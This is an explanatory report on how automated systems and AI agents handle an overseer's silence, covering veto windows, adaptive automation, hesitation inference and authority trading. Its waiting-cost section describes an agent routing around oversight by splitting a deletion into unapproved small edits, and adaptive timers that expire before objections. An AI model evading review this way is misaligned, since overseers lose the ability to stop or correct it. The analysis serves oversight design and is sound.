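# Risks when AI systems model and adapt to their human overseers' hesitation

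## What an overseer's pause can mean, and who acts during it

Many automated systems work under human supervision. A pilot watches an autopilot, a plant worker watches a control computer, and a software engineer approves or refuses the commands of an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. This report calls the supervising person the overseer, meaning someone with the task and the authority to approve, stop, correct or reverse what the system does. Research on aircraft and industrial plants uses the word operator. Overseers rarely answer at once. They may be reading, checking, doubting or taking a phone call, and they sometimes refuse. A system can measure the delay and respond by waiting longer, sending a reminder, asking somebody else, or going ahead without an answer.

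### Sixty seconds without an answer

Suppose an AI agent is tidying an online shop's order database. It finds a column of old discount codes that no program has read for thirty days, and asks its overseer, an engineer at the shop, for permission to delete the column from the live database. If the deletion is a mistake, someone will have to restore a backup, which takes hours and loses every order that came in after the backup. After sixty seconds, the engineer has not answered.

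The overseer may be reading the request and comparing the column's name with a list of the shop's programs. In that case, she has spent nearly the whole minute on the review the agent requested, and the agent should leave her alone and keep the details visible.

She may also be away from her desk and have seen nothing, in which case waiting longer won't produce a review. Messaging her phone or asking a colleague with the same authority would help. Meanwhile, the column should stay where it is.

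She may be at her desk but overloaded, with a payment outage and eleven other requests to deal with. A reminder would add to her load. The request about the old column isn't urgent, so the agent can withdraw it and resend it in the afternoon.

Or she may be about to object. She half remembers that the finance department reads those codes once a quarter, which a thirty-day log could easily miss, and she is looking for the message that would confirm it. In that case, the agent would be making a serious mistake if it treated her silence as approval.

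A pause can also come from the way the work is set up. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the "passive information processor", a person who watches another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. People in this role tend to lose track of the state of the process, and operators outside the control loop often respond to a fault more slowly than those running the process themselves. The shop's overseer has such a role. If the agent has done all the database work for months, she spends part of her minute relearning the state of the database, which she used to know from memory.

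Hesitation is the observable delay before an overseer answers or acts, whatever its cause. Deliberation is the part of that delay she spends reading, checking or deciding. A clock measures only hesitation. A sixty-second delay may be all deliberation or none, so working out how much of it was deliberation takes other evidence, such as eye movements, scrolling or past response times.

### Ten ways to divide a decision

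Who acts while she is silent depends on a rule somebody chose beforehand. The usual vocabulary for such rules comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Because full autonomy was beyond the technology of the time, it set out a scale of ten ways a person and a computer could share a decision. Later authors usually print a condensed list in place of the original three-page table. The list below applies Sheridan's own condensed version from 1987, which Prinzel (2003) reprinted for NASA in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, to the shop's database. Levels 5 and 6 use Sheridan's exact words.

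| Level | What the computer does | If the overseer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The column stays |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The column stays |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The column stays |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The column stays |
| 5 | "Executes that suggestion if the human approves" | The column stays |
| 6 | "Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The agent deletes the column when the time runs out |
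| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The column has already gone, and she knows |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the human asks | The column has already gone, and she may not know |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if the computer decides to | The column has already gone, and she may not know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The column has already gone |

The agent does almost the same work at levels 5 and 6, picking the change and running it. But the overseer's silence blocks the change at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

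The 1978 table allowed the human more time. At level 6, as quoted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". Whether time is plentiful depends on what the human needs, whereas a restricted time could be as short as two seconds. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), which uses the scale to grade the risk of AI tools for programmers, prints a version in which the human can veto an action before the computer takes it, with no mention of time. A designer can therefore cite level 6 both for a system that gives the overseer an hour to stop it and for one that gives her no real chance to.

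The condensed lists also dropped the original title, which, as Johnson and colleagues point out, limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent's job may have hundreds of steps, and each can have its own level. The shop's agent might search the logs at level 8 and delete columns only at level 5. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The original scale broke each level into elements such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it, but it had no element for stopping, even though level 6 makes no sense without one.

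A more basic complaint is that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation always looks like less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" for this reason, puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues for high levels of both. The shop's agent could combine the two by finding the column, testing the change and writing the command without help, then waiting for her approval. The ten levels are still used, though. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software in which a person and a program analyse data together, sorts systems by them but found only five of the ten in the systems it reviewed.

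### What silence does under consent and under exception

Level 5 follows the consent rule, under which the system acts only after a human says yes, and Level 6 follows the exception rule, under which it acts unless a human says no. The exception rule creates a veto window, the time between notice of an action and the last moment anyone can stop it. Human-factors researchers call the two rules management by consent and management by exception, and *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of airline pilots, used these terms with its respondents. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception in air traffic control, where planners proposed to give aircraft more control over their own flight paths and have controllers step in only for exceptions.

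If the shop uses the exception rule with a sixty-second window, the agent deletes the column whether the overseer is reading, at lunch, fighting the outage, or looking for the message from finance. Under the consent rule, the agent leaves the column in place in all four cases, but the job stalls whenever she is out. Under either rule, the agent responds the same way regardless of why she is silent, even though the cases deserve different treatment.

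A stalled job does little harm when it only involves an old column. But if the agent had asked to block a stolen password that a thief was using at that moment, an hour of silence under the consent rule would do real harm, and a short veto window would look much better. The right rule for an action depends on how much damage a wrong action would do, how hard it would be to undo, and what happens in the meantime if nobody acts.

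A timer does not show whether a system will act or drop its proposal if the overseer doesn't respond. The *Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* describes a program that proposes to merge or split groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks the accept button. A timer in such a program can withdraw the offer when it runs out. The message "you have sixty seconds to respond" is compatible with either rule, and an overseer who guesses wrong will misjudge what she can safely ignore.

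In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the researcher John Schulman proposed a form of the consent rule for AI agents, in which sufficiently capable systems should ask for human approval whenever they make an important decision. Schulman calls this a leash, but concedes that the word is slightly off because the model itself would enforce the restriction. The model therefore seems to keep at least some of the judgement about which decisions are important. If the shop's agent classes the deletion as routine tidying, it won't ask for approval, and the overseer will have no chance to pause.

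### Who changes the rule, and who sets the timer

The rule can change during a job. In adaptable automation, only the human changes the machine's level of control. The overseer might set test databases to level 6 and the live one to level 5, and those settings stay until she changes them. Adaptive automation changes its own level in response to conditions or to the operator's estimated workload, alertness or attention. An adaptive version of the shop's agent could detect that she has twenty requests waiting and move the live database from level 5 to level 6 by itself. Prinzel reports a consensus that adaptive automation can cover anything from level 3 to level 9. That range includes the move from level 5, where silence blocks an action, to level 6, where silence permits it.

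There is a serious argument for letting the machine make the switch. Rouse, an early researcher whom Prinzel quotes, held that a machine should give more help when demands rise so far that human performance would otherwise suffer. Rouse thought the machine would probably have to start that help itself, because the person who needs it already has too much to do. But an overseer too busy to ask for help may also be too busy to notice that her silence now counts as permission. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea of adaptive automation back to 1960 but still list the relative merits of adaptation by the system and adaptation by the user among the unresolved issues.

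The timer can likewise be fixed or adapted to the overseer. A fixed timer gives every overseer sixty seconds for every request. Sixty seconds may be a poor choice, but an overseer can know the limit and plan around it. An adaptive timer records how long each overseer takes and sets the wait to match, which is a small-scale form of adaptive automation. This could help her. If she usually spends three minutes on a deletion, the system could extend the window for deletions to five.

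A system could also learn a waiting time that is too short for objections. Suppose the overseer has answered 200 requests. She approved 190, typically after 12 seconds, and rejected the other 10, never in less than 90 seconds, because an objection takes longer to work out than an approval. If the system learns from her typical answer, it might settle on a 30-second window, two and a half times what she seems to need. That window would have closed before every one of her objections, which are the only answers that make any difference under the exception rule.

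### When deliberation counts as delay

Designers have a reason to want shorter waits. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on the supervision of autonomous systems, states that machines can make many decisions quickly, whereas human time is expensive and human answers are slow. A designer may therefore give an agent an objective with a waiting cost, a penalty for each unit of time the agent spends waiting for a human.

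Suppose the shop's agent loses one point for every ten seconds it spends waiting for the overseer. It then loses six points in a minute, whether she is checking the request carefully or eating lunch. Its score would go up if she read less, and further if it sent her no requests at all, for instance by emptying the column through many small edits that need no approval instead of one deletion that does. This would be routing around oversight, which means getting an action done without the human review that should have come first.

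This arithmetic shows only that the incentive exists. An agent might never try the small edits during training, or might lose more points for them than it saves. Only evidence about trained agents can show whether a system that counts deliberation as delay learns to avoid review.

Overseers could run out of time even if no agent ever learned any such thing, so it also matters which designs protect the time to veto. According to guidance from the University of York on human control of AI, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. The shop's overseer has to see the request, find out who still uses the column, and press a stop button that takes effect before the deletion begins. The time this takes will vary with the person and the change, and the button is no use to her if the veto window closes while she is still searching for the message from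 finance.

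## How systems infer hesitation from physiology, behaviour and response time

A system needs more than elapsed time to tell whether an overseer is reading or away. Two lines of research offer relevant evidence. Human-factors researchers estimated operator state, meaning a person's workload, alertness or attention, from brain activity, heartbeats and eye movements. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers used response time, the interval between a question and its answer, to study what a slow answer reveals about the choice. Neither group was trying to detect an objection as it forms, so their results need some adapting before they apply to an overseer's pause.

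### From signal to response

Stephens, Dehais and colleagues (2018), in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, describe the usual steps, which are the same as in a brain-computer interface. Sensors record a signal, such as the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). Software removes disturbances such as eye blinks and reduces the rest to features, such as the average power in one frequency band. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, uses the features to estimate the operator's state, and a decision unit picks a response. The response changes the operator's task, which changes the signal, forming what these researchers call a biocybernetic loop.

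The online shop could build the same chain without electrodes, using the overseer's scrolling, typing and mouse movements as the signal. Useful features might be the seconds since her last scroll and the share of the request that has appeared on her screen. The classifier would then label her as reading, absent or overloaded during a pause, and the agent would choose its response based on that label.

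An error at any step in the chain carries through to the end, and Stephens and colleagues warn that help triggered by mistake can harm the operator. They also doubt that workload, the usual target, is the right thing to estimate, because it gives only one general reading. They would rather estimate attention, and they point to eye movements that distinguish two problems, either of which might leave an alarm unanswered for a minute. People whose attention has locked onto one thing look at it for a long time, while people in something like a panic move their eyes constantly without settling on anything.

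### The engagement index and its loop

The best-known signal of this kind came out of NASA. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of turning an EEG into one number for engagement and settled on

engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power).

The Greek letters name frequency bands. Freeman (1995) repeated the experiment in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* and defined theta as 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha as 8 to 13 and beta as 13 to 22. Beta power often rises with arousal, and other research had linked low attention to less beta and more theta. If beta is 30% of total power, alpha 40% and theta 20%, the index is 0.5. If the person's attention drops and the shares become 20%, 50% and 30%, the index falls to 0.25.

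Pope and colleagues had no independent measure of engagement, so they tested each candidate index by using it to switch a task between manual and automatic and observing how often the task switched. If doing the task by hand raises engagement and watching lowers it, negative feedback should cause frequent switching, because a rising index switches the task to automatic and a falling index switches it back to manual. Positive feedback reverses the rule. A rising index then keeps the person at the controls, which raises the index further, so the task should stay in one mode for long stretches. An index unrelated to engagement should show no such difference between the two rules. The chosen formula showed the largest difference.

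The test is ingenious, but it only links the index to the effect of the task mode and does not show what the operator is thinking about.

Pope's team had tested six people. Freeman tested 36 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting marker centred while a computer updated an index from four scalp electrodes every two seconds. Control of the task switched between student and machine depending on whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. Freeman tested each of three candidate indices on twelve students, and only the NASA formula produced consistently more switches under negative feedback. Average tracking error was about 8% lower under negative feedback than under positive (11.07 against 12.03), but technical problems left performance data for only 18 students. Positive feedback is also a weak comparison, because it returns the task to the machine just as the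 person is losing interest.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether reading the operator's state helps. Half of their students had a tracking task that switched modes according to their own EEG. Each of the others was paired with a student in that group and got the same switches at the same moments, regardless of their own EEG. Among the 36 students whose data the researchers analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, fault detection or reported workload. The one hint of a benefit was in memory for the instrument readings, which was poor among students whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation when the switching followed somebody else's EEG. The group switched by their own EEG showed no such deficit. Bailey and colleagues also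 cite three earlier studies in which EEG-driven switching improved manual tracking, so the evidence is mixed, and their own groups were small enough to miss a modest effect.

### What a classifier's accuracy refers to

Later systems replaced the single formula with many features and a trained classifier. In Wilson and Russell's 2003 paper, *Real-time assessment of mental workload using psychophysiological measures and artificial neural networks*, seven people worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks modelled on flying. Six channels of EEG and measures of eye, heart and breathing activity gave 43 features. Neural networks classified the participants' state while they worked, with 85% accuracy at baseline, 82% when the task was easy and 86% when it was hard. Random guessing among the three conditions would have been right about a third of the time.

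Such a study scores its classifier against the task difficulty the experimenter set. A classifier that scores 86% is detecting hard tasks from their effects on the body. This is useful, but a person can find a hard task comfortable or an easy one confusing. Experimenters cannot set whether a person is about to object the way they set difficulty, so a developer who wanted to train a classifier on objections would have to collect examples some other way.

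Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when the state it detects is rare. For example, if an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, a classifier that is right 85% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded, will raise about 43 correct alarms and 143 false ones in 1,000 readings.

Whether the estimate helps depends on what the system does with it. *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data on Operator Functional State* (Christensen, Estepp and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment by Wilson and Russell in which people controlled simulated uncrewed aircraft and evaluated possible targets. When the classifier's output indicated high workload, the system gave them more time to look, and performance rose by about 50%. The equivalent for an overseer would be a longer veto window when she is struggling.

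Ting, Nassef and colleagues used their estimate to shift work to the computer. In *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state (OFS)*, published in 2010, trained volunteers managed the air in a simulated space capsule, keeping oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. The system combined the part of heart-rate variability that repeats about every ten seconds with a task load index, the ratio of theta power at the front of the head to alpha power further back. A set of if-then rules with graded categories such as "small" and "big" used these two signals to predict how long the air would stay within limits. The computer took over one more step of the control if the system predicted trouble, and handed a step back if neither the prediction nor the actual error warranted help.

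In a live test with nine people, the predictive version had fewer errors and less reported strain than a simpler system that added automation only after the air had gone out of limits. It also kept automation at a higher average level, so some of the gain may come from the computer doing more of the work. The comparison can't separate that effect from the value of reading the operator correctly. A control group with the same high level of automation and no sensors would have helped.

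Heart-rate variability and the task load index were weaker signals than the result suggests. In the preparatory experiments with eleven people, heart-rate variability changed with workload, but not significantly, while the task load index just reached statistical significance. Ting and colleagues concede that a low task load index is "in itself ambiguous" because the load may be low, the person may not be trying, or the person may be exhausted. Heart-rate variability also remains in question. *Mayday, Mayday!* (2025), which concerns assistants for airline cockpits, centres on whether it is a suitable indicator of the pilot's state.

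Physiological measures can also be too slow. Bailey's engagement index used the last 20 seconds of EEG, Freeman's used the last 40, and Ting's live system averaged its signals over 128 seconds. A 128-second average taken at the end of a 60-second pause mostly describes what the overseer was doing before the request arrived. These measures work for slow changes like fatigue over a shift, but they are poorly suited to explaining why someone has not answered yet.

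### New days and new people

Christensen and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one day still works on another. Eight people practised the Multi-Attribute Task Battery until their scores stopped improving, then returned on five days spread over a month. The researchers computed 193 features from 19 EEG channels and from eye and heart sensors, and trained three kinds of classifier to separate easy from hard periods.

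On data from the same day, the classifiers were right about 99% of the time. On a new day, the best one, a neural network trained on four other days, was right 83% of the time. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred within hours, and a gap of two weeks was no worse than a gap of one day. Accuracy fell partly because some features reversed. In the same person, a measure could be higher in the hard task on the first day and lower in the hard task on the second, which the first day's data could not have revealed.

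The 99% score probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy. Each example covered 40 seconds and shared 35 of them with its neighbour, and the researchers picked the test examples at random from the same pool as the training examples. A test example could therefore consist mostly of data the classifier was trained on. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may have raised the shortest-interval score, so the drop to 83% on a new day may be smaller than it looks.

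Recalibrating with two and a half minutes each of easy and hard work from the new day improved accuracy over the following minutes and, to a lesser degree, over the following hours. A remote pilot could do five minutes of calibration at the start of each shift, but it's harder to imagine an office engineer doing so before approving database changes.

Researchers mostly fitted these systems to each person, which left open whether they would work for new people. Christensen's team trained every classifier on one individual's data. Ting and colleagues used the same rules for all participants but weighted them separately for each person, and adjusted the scaling in an extra session before the live experiment. Even so, they thought the differences between individuals might be too large for adjusted weights to fix. A classifier's success with one overseer after practice is therefore poor evidence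 that it will work for her replacement.

People also adapt to the sensors. Stephens and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants practised guessing which of six ranges their engagement level was in, and reached 70% accuracy. They later kept their engagement within a narrower band, which reduced the number of mode switches, and they performed better and reported less workload. Adapting helped in this case, but an overseer who learns that the agent treats a still mouse as absence can also learn to move the mouse just to appear present.

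### How a close choice takes longer

Response time can be measured without electrodes, and psychologists explain it precisely with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence over time. A running total starts at zero, rises with evidence for one option and falls with evidence for the other, and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold at +a or −a. The observed response time is this decision time plus the time taken to notice the question and press the key.

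With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of choosing the favoured option is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)), and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. A close choice has a small v, so the total wanders for a long time before it reaches either threshold. For a threshold of a = 2, the formulas give these values:

| Drift rate v | Chance of choosing the favoured option | Average decision time |
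|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly indifferent) | 59.9% | 3.9 seconds |
| 1 (clear preference) | 98.2% | 1.9 seconds |
| 2 (twice as strong) | 99.97% | 1.0 second |

The last two rows show why response times are of interest. To someone who sees only the choices, the two preferences look almost identical, because one person departs from the favoured option once in 56 choices and the other about once in 3,000. Their decision times differ by a factor of two, and that difference shows up almost at once. If each choice scores +1 for the favoured option and −1 for the other, the average score divided by the average decision time is exactly v/a. For a fixed threshold, this ratio grows in direct proportion to the strength of the preference.

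Machine-learning researchers have used response times to train reward models, programs that score an AI system's outputs by how much people would like them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines choices with response times in a learner that selects which comparisons to show a person. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) removes the need to select comparisons carefully. It proves that, for linear reward models, the error of the usual choices-only method grows exponentially with the size of the true preferences, while the error of its own method grows only linearly. Its method is also designed so that small mistakes in modelling response time have little effect on the learned reward. The method consistently performed best in the paper's experiments, but those used synthetic and partly synthetic data, without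 the interruptions, such as phone calls, that delay real people's answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response time as a sign of how strong a preference is, aiming to train reward models on less data.

This reasoning can go badly wrong when applied to an overseer. In the drift-diffusion model, a slow answer usually means that the person has only a weak preference between the options. But the engineer who refuses the deletion after spending two minutes looking for a message from finance may object very strongly. She was slow because the evidence was hard to find. A system that treated slow refusals as weak would give the least weight to the answers she worked hardest on.

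The model allows for other causes of delay, and a single response time isn't enough to distinguish them. A cautious overseer has a higher threshold and takes longer over every decision. One who approves nearly every request may start closer to the approval threshold and further from the refusal threshold, so her refusals take longer on average. The extra time for noticing the question can include a whole lunch break. Psychologists call responses distorted by such distractions contaminant reaction times and use special methods to handle them when fitting the model. These responses are a nuisance in laboratory data, but they may make up most of the data from an office.

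### Reading one pause

Even when a system can't determine why an overseer is silent, it can assign a probability to each explanation and update it as evidence arrives. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence given that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the shop's agent starts with a prior of 0.5 that the overseer is reviewing the request, 0.4 that she is away and 0.1 that she is working out an objection. Pauses longer than sixty seconds happen in 20% of ordinary reviews, 90% of absences and 70% of objections.

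| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a pause over 60 seconds | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Away | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Objecting | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

After a minute, absence is by far the most likely explanation. But the probability of an objection has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.13, because ordinary reviews are usually over by then. If the agent keeps only the most likely label, "away", it loses that information. A 0.13 chance of an objection may be small enough to ignore when sending a reminder, but it is surely too large to ignore when deleting a column that finance still uses.

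One more piece of evidence can reverse this estimate. Suppose the overseer scrolled through the request ten seconds ago, and a recent scroll occurs in 60% of long reviews, 50% of long objections and only 1% of long absences. The probabilities become 0.61 for reviewing, 0.36 for objecting and 0.04 for away (the sum exceeds one because of rounding). A scroll is much easier to record than an EEG, and here it is stronger evidence about whether anybody is reading than the full minute of silence was. It helps very little in predicting whether a review will end in approval or refusal, since the two look alike from outside.

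The accuracy of the result depends on the list of explanations and the records behind the percentages. This list omits the overloaded overseer, so a model that uses it will misclassify her as one of the other cases, however long it observes her. The records can also be biased. If the shop has always run the exception rule with a sixty-second window, every recorded veto arrived within sixty seconds, because later objections came after the deletion and weren't counted. An agent that learned from those records would estimate the chance of a pause over sixty seconds, given an objection, at zero instead of 0.7. Its estimated probability of an objection would therefore drop to zero at the sixty-first second, while the true probability was rising.

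## How adaptive automation takes authority from a slow operator

An estimate of an operator's state affects the task only when a rule connects it to control. In adaptive automation, the rule specifies a trigger, which is a condition that makes the machine raise or lower its own level of control. Some changes transfer only work, such as keeping a marker centred, while others transfer authority, the power to decide which action goes ahead and to reverse it. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls it "trading" control when human and computer take turns being responsible for a function, and "sharing" when both work on it at once. Trading poses the harder problem for a slow operator, because she may lose her turn while she is still thinking.

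### Five triggers that a careful operator can set off

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists five kinds of trigger that need no request from the operator: critical events, operator performance, operator physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these. An operator can set off any of them without making a mistake.

A critical-event trigger responds to a specific event, such as high ground ahead of an aircraft. Inagaki considers it the simplest kind to build, because the designer has to detect only the event and can ignore the operator's state of mind. But the operator's failure to respond can be part of the event. One collision avoidance system for combat aircraft gives a "pull-up" warning and takes the controls if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing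 Comfort and Safety*, describes a similar rule for cars. A car warns a man driving fast on a dark night of an obstacle. He looks, sees nothing, and wonders whether the alarm is false. The computer detects no response and applies the brakes. The rule does not distinguish a driver who is checking a warning that might be false from one who has fallen asleep.

A performance trigger switches automation on when the operator's score crosses a threshold. If faster work scores higher, double-checking lowers the score. The score may instead come from a secondary task. In an air traffic simulation by Kaber and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins review, students cleared aircraft for landing and watched a gauge when they had attention to spare. Poor performance on the gauge counted as a sign of high workload and switched automation on. A student who ignored the gauge to study two converging aircraft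 would have triggered the switch, even though the aircraft were more important.

A behavioural trigger can also return work to the human. In another of Inagaki's examples, a car helps the driver stay in the lane and measures how much he steers. If he steers little for a while, the computer infers that he may be drowsy or too reliant on the system, and returns the steering to him. But a driver who is watching the road closely and is satisfied with the car's steering would also steer little.

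Physiological triggers have a different weakness, which is that signs of mental effort, such as wider pupils, also appear when an operator thinks hard about a doubtful request. She may cross the overload threshold because she is reviewing the request, and the machine then takes the task from her halfway through. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate classifier. O'Hara and Higgins also warn that a signal hovering around the threshold could switch automation on and off repeatedly. They cite Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the system wait briefly to see whether the new state lasts. A brief wait would filter out a two-second spike in effort, but the system could still take over during a ninety-second check.

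Adaptive systems use models of the operator to infer what she is doing. Inagaki describes one type that compares her actions with scripts for familiar tasks, then looks for a plan that would fit her known goals, and sends anything it can't match to an error monitor. The online shop's script for reviewing a deletion might consist of opening the request, reading it and clicking a button, so searching last quarter's messages from the finance department wouldn't match it. The more unusual the overseer's reason for doubt, the more her checking will look like a mistake. Other models use queueing theory and treat the operator as a single server with tasks waiting in line, so one long, careful review looks like a server falling behind.

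Hybrid triggers combine several kinds of evidence, which should make up for the weaknesses of each. This works less well when the triggers err on the same occasions. If a response-time trigger and a pupil trigger each misfire on 10% of careful pauses, and their errors are independent, a machine that acts only when both fire will misfire on 1% of those pauses. But a difficult request both lengthens the pause and widens the pupils, so the true rate could be as high as 10%. If either trigger is enough, the rate is between 10% and 19%.

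### The takeoff that cannot wait

The best argument for letting a machine take authority anyway comes from a decision with a fixed deadline. If a warning indicates an engine failure while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must continue the takeoff or reject it. The standard rule depends on V1, the takeoff decision speed, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. Below V1, the pilot should reject the takeoff. At or above V1, the pilot should continue, climb and return for an emergency landing.

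The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. If the pilot starts braking too late, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. According to Inagaki, such accidents happen every year after pilots inappropriately reject a takeoff.

Inagaki's probability model of this decision includes the aircraft's speed relative to V1, the true condition of the engine, and a sensor that can give a false alert. It also includes the pilot's understanding, which may be right, wrong or unsettled. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, so a competent pilot may hesitate to call the alert true or false. The losses from a wrong or late decision depend on the situation. Given that an alert has sounded, the model multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results to get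 an expected loss. It does this with the human in authority and with the computer in authority, then compares the two.

Inagaki proved that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot, because neither the computer nor the pilot has the lower expected loss at every speed. The pilot must have authority far below V1, and the computer must have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the right choice depends on the situation.

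A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the answer changes. It is cruder than Inagaki's model, because it assumes that a pilot who does not hesitate is always right. Let

- p be the probability that the engine has really failed, given an alert;
- h be the probability that the pilot hesitates;
- L be the loss when hesitation delays the response to a real failure;
- U be the loss from a needless rejection.

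If the machine rejects the takeoff at every alert below V1, its expected loss is (1 − p) × U, from the false alerts. If the pilot decides, the expected loss is p × h × L. The machine should have authority when

p × h × L > (1 − p) × U.

The table sets U at 1 and gives the expected loss of a pilot who hesitates one time in ten (h = 0.1) and of one who always hesitates (h = 1).

| Situation | p | L | Pilot decides, h = 0.1 | Pilot decides, h = 1 | Machine decides |
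|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Almost at V1 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Almost at V1, more false alerts | 0.3 | 20 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.7 |

Far below V1, the pilot should decide even if hesitation is certain, because plenty of runway is left and a delay does little harm. Just below V1, with a good sensor, the machine should decide even though this pilot rarely hesitates. Learning that the pilot is hesitating changes who should have authority in only one of the three cases, the last row, where the pilot otherwise has a slight advantage.

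In the last row, the measurement may also come too late. A machine that watches the pilot for a second to confirm the hesitation has used half or all of the available time. Inagaki's condition for the computer's authority refers to the *possibility* that the pilot will hesitate, so authority can be assigned in advance, without timing the pilot.

Inagaki also asked whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. The usual "Engine failure" message calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki proposed adding the word "Go" or "Abort". The analysis showed that the pilot could keep authority throughout only with a change of this kind. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than with trading authority.

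### What the takeoff model takes for granted

The result depends on the machine being trustworthy. Inagaki's model allows for a false alert from the sensor, but its listed assumptions do not mention the computer carrying out the wrong action. Elsewhere in the chapter, Inagaki calls it unrealistic to assume that computers never fail, and mentions hardware faults, software errors and bad data. If operators have to watch for such failures, giving the computer authority adds to their work. In the simplified formula, any further way for the machine to be wrong increases its expected loss and moves the point of transfer closer to V1.

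The value of p depends on how often engines fail as well as on the quality of the sensor. Engine failures are rare, so many alerts may be false even if the sensor is good, as with the detection of overload. Similarly, an AI agent that is "usually right" about which database columns are unused may be right less often about the requests over which its overseer hesitates, and its accuracy on those requests is what matters.

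In this model, delay does little harm for most of the run, but the harm rises steeply as the aircraft approaches V1. The aircraft also keeps accelerating while the pilot thinks, so doing nothing amounts to choosing to continue. By contrast, the unused column in the shop's database will be just as easy to delete tomorrow, and leaving it alone keeps both options open.

The simplified formula also treats the pilot's hesitation as unrelated to whether the alert is true. That assumption is doubtful for any overseer who hesitates because something looks wrong. Suppose 95% of an agent's proposals are sound, and the overseer pauses for more than a minute over 20% of the sound ones and 70% of the bad ones. After a long pause, the probability that the proposal is sound falls from 95% to 84%, and the expected loss from acting without her roughly triples. A rule that treats the pause only as a sign of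 slowness, and not also as evidence against the proposal, will take authority from her too often.

### Who should control the change

Inagaki's chapter describes earlier laboratory evidence for and against letting the computer, rather than the human, decide when to automate a task. Harris and colleagues found that letting the human decide could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In another of their experiments, tired people were less likely to turn automation on even when they were supposed to. But Hancock and colleagues found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate a tracking task.

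A computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared three levels of automation during an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6, where the machine acts unless the human vetoes the action in time, had the shortest expected completion time. But level 7, where the machine acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the operator. No people took part, so the simulation could not show whether a real operator would have used the veto well.

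In an experiment often cited in this debate, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had students track and eliminate moving targets while watching a secondary task. Automation came on and off according to a fixed schedule, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the human or the machine should control the changes. As O'Hara and Higgins summarise the results, performance and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) depended mainly on how much of the task the machine did. Low levels of automation gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave better awareness. The switching mainly affected workload and the secondary task.

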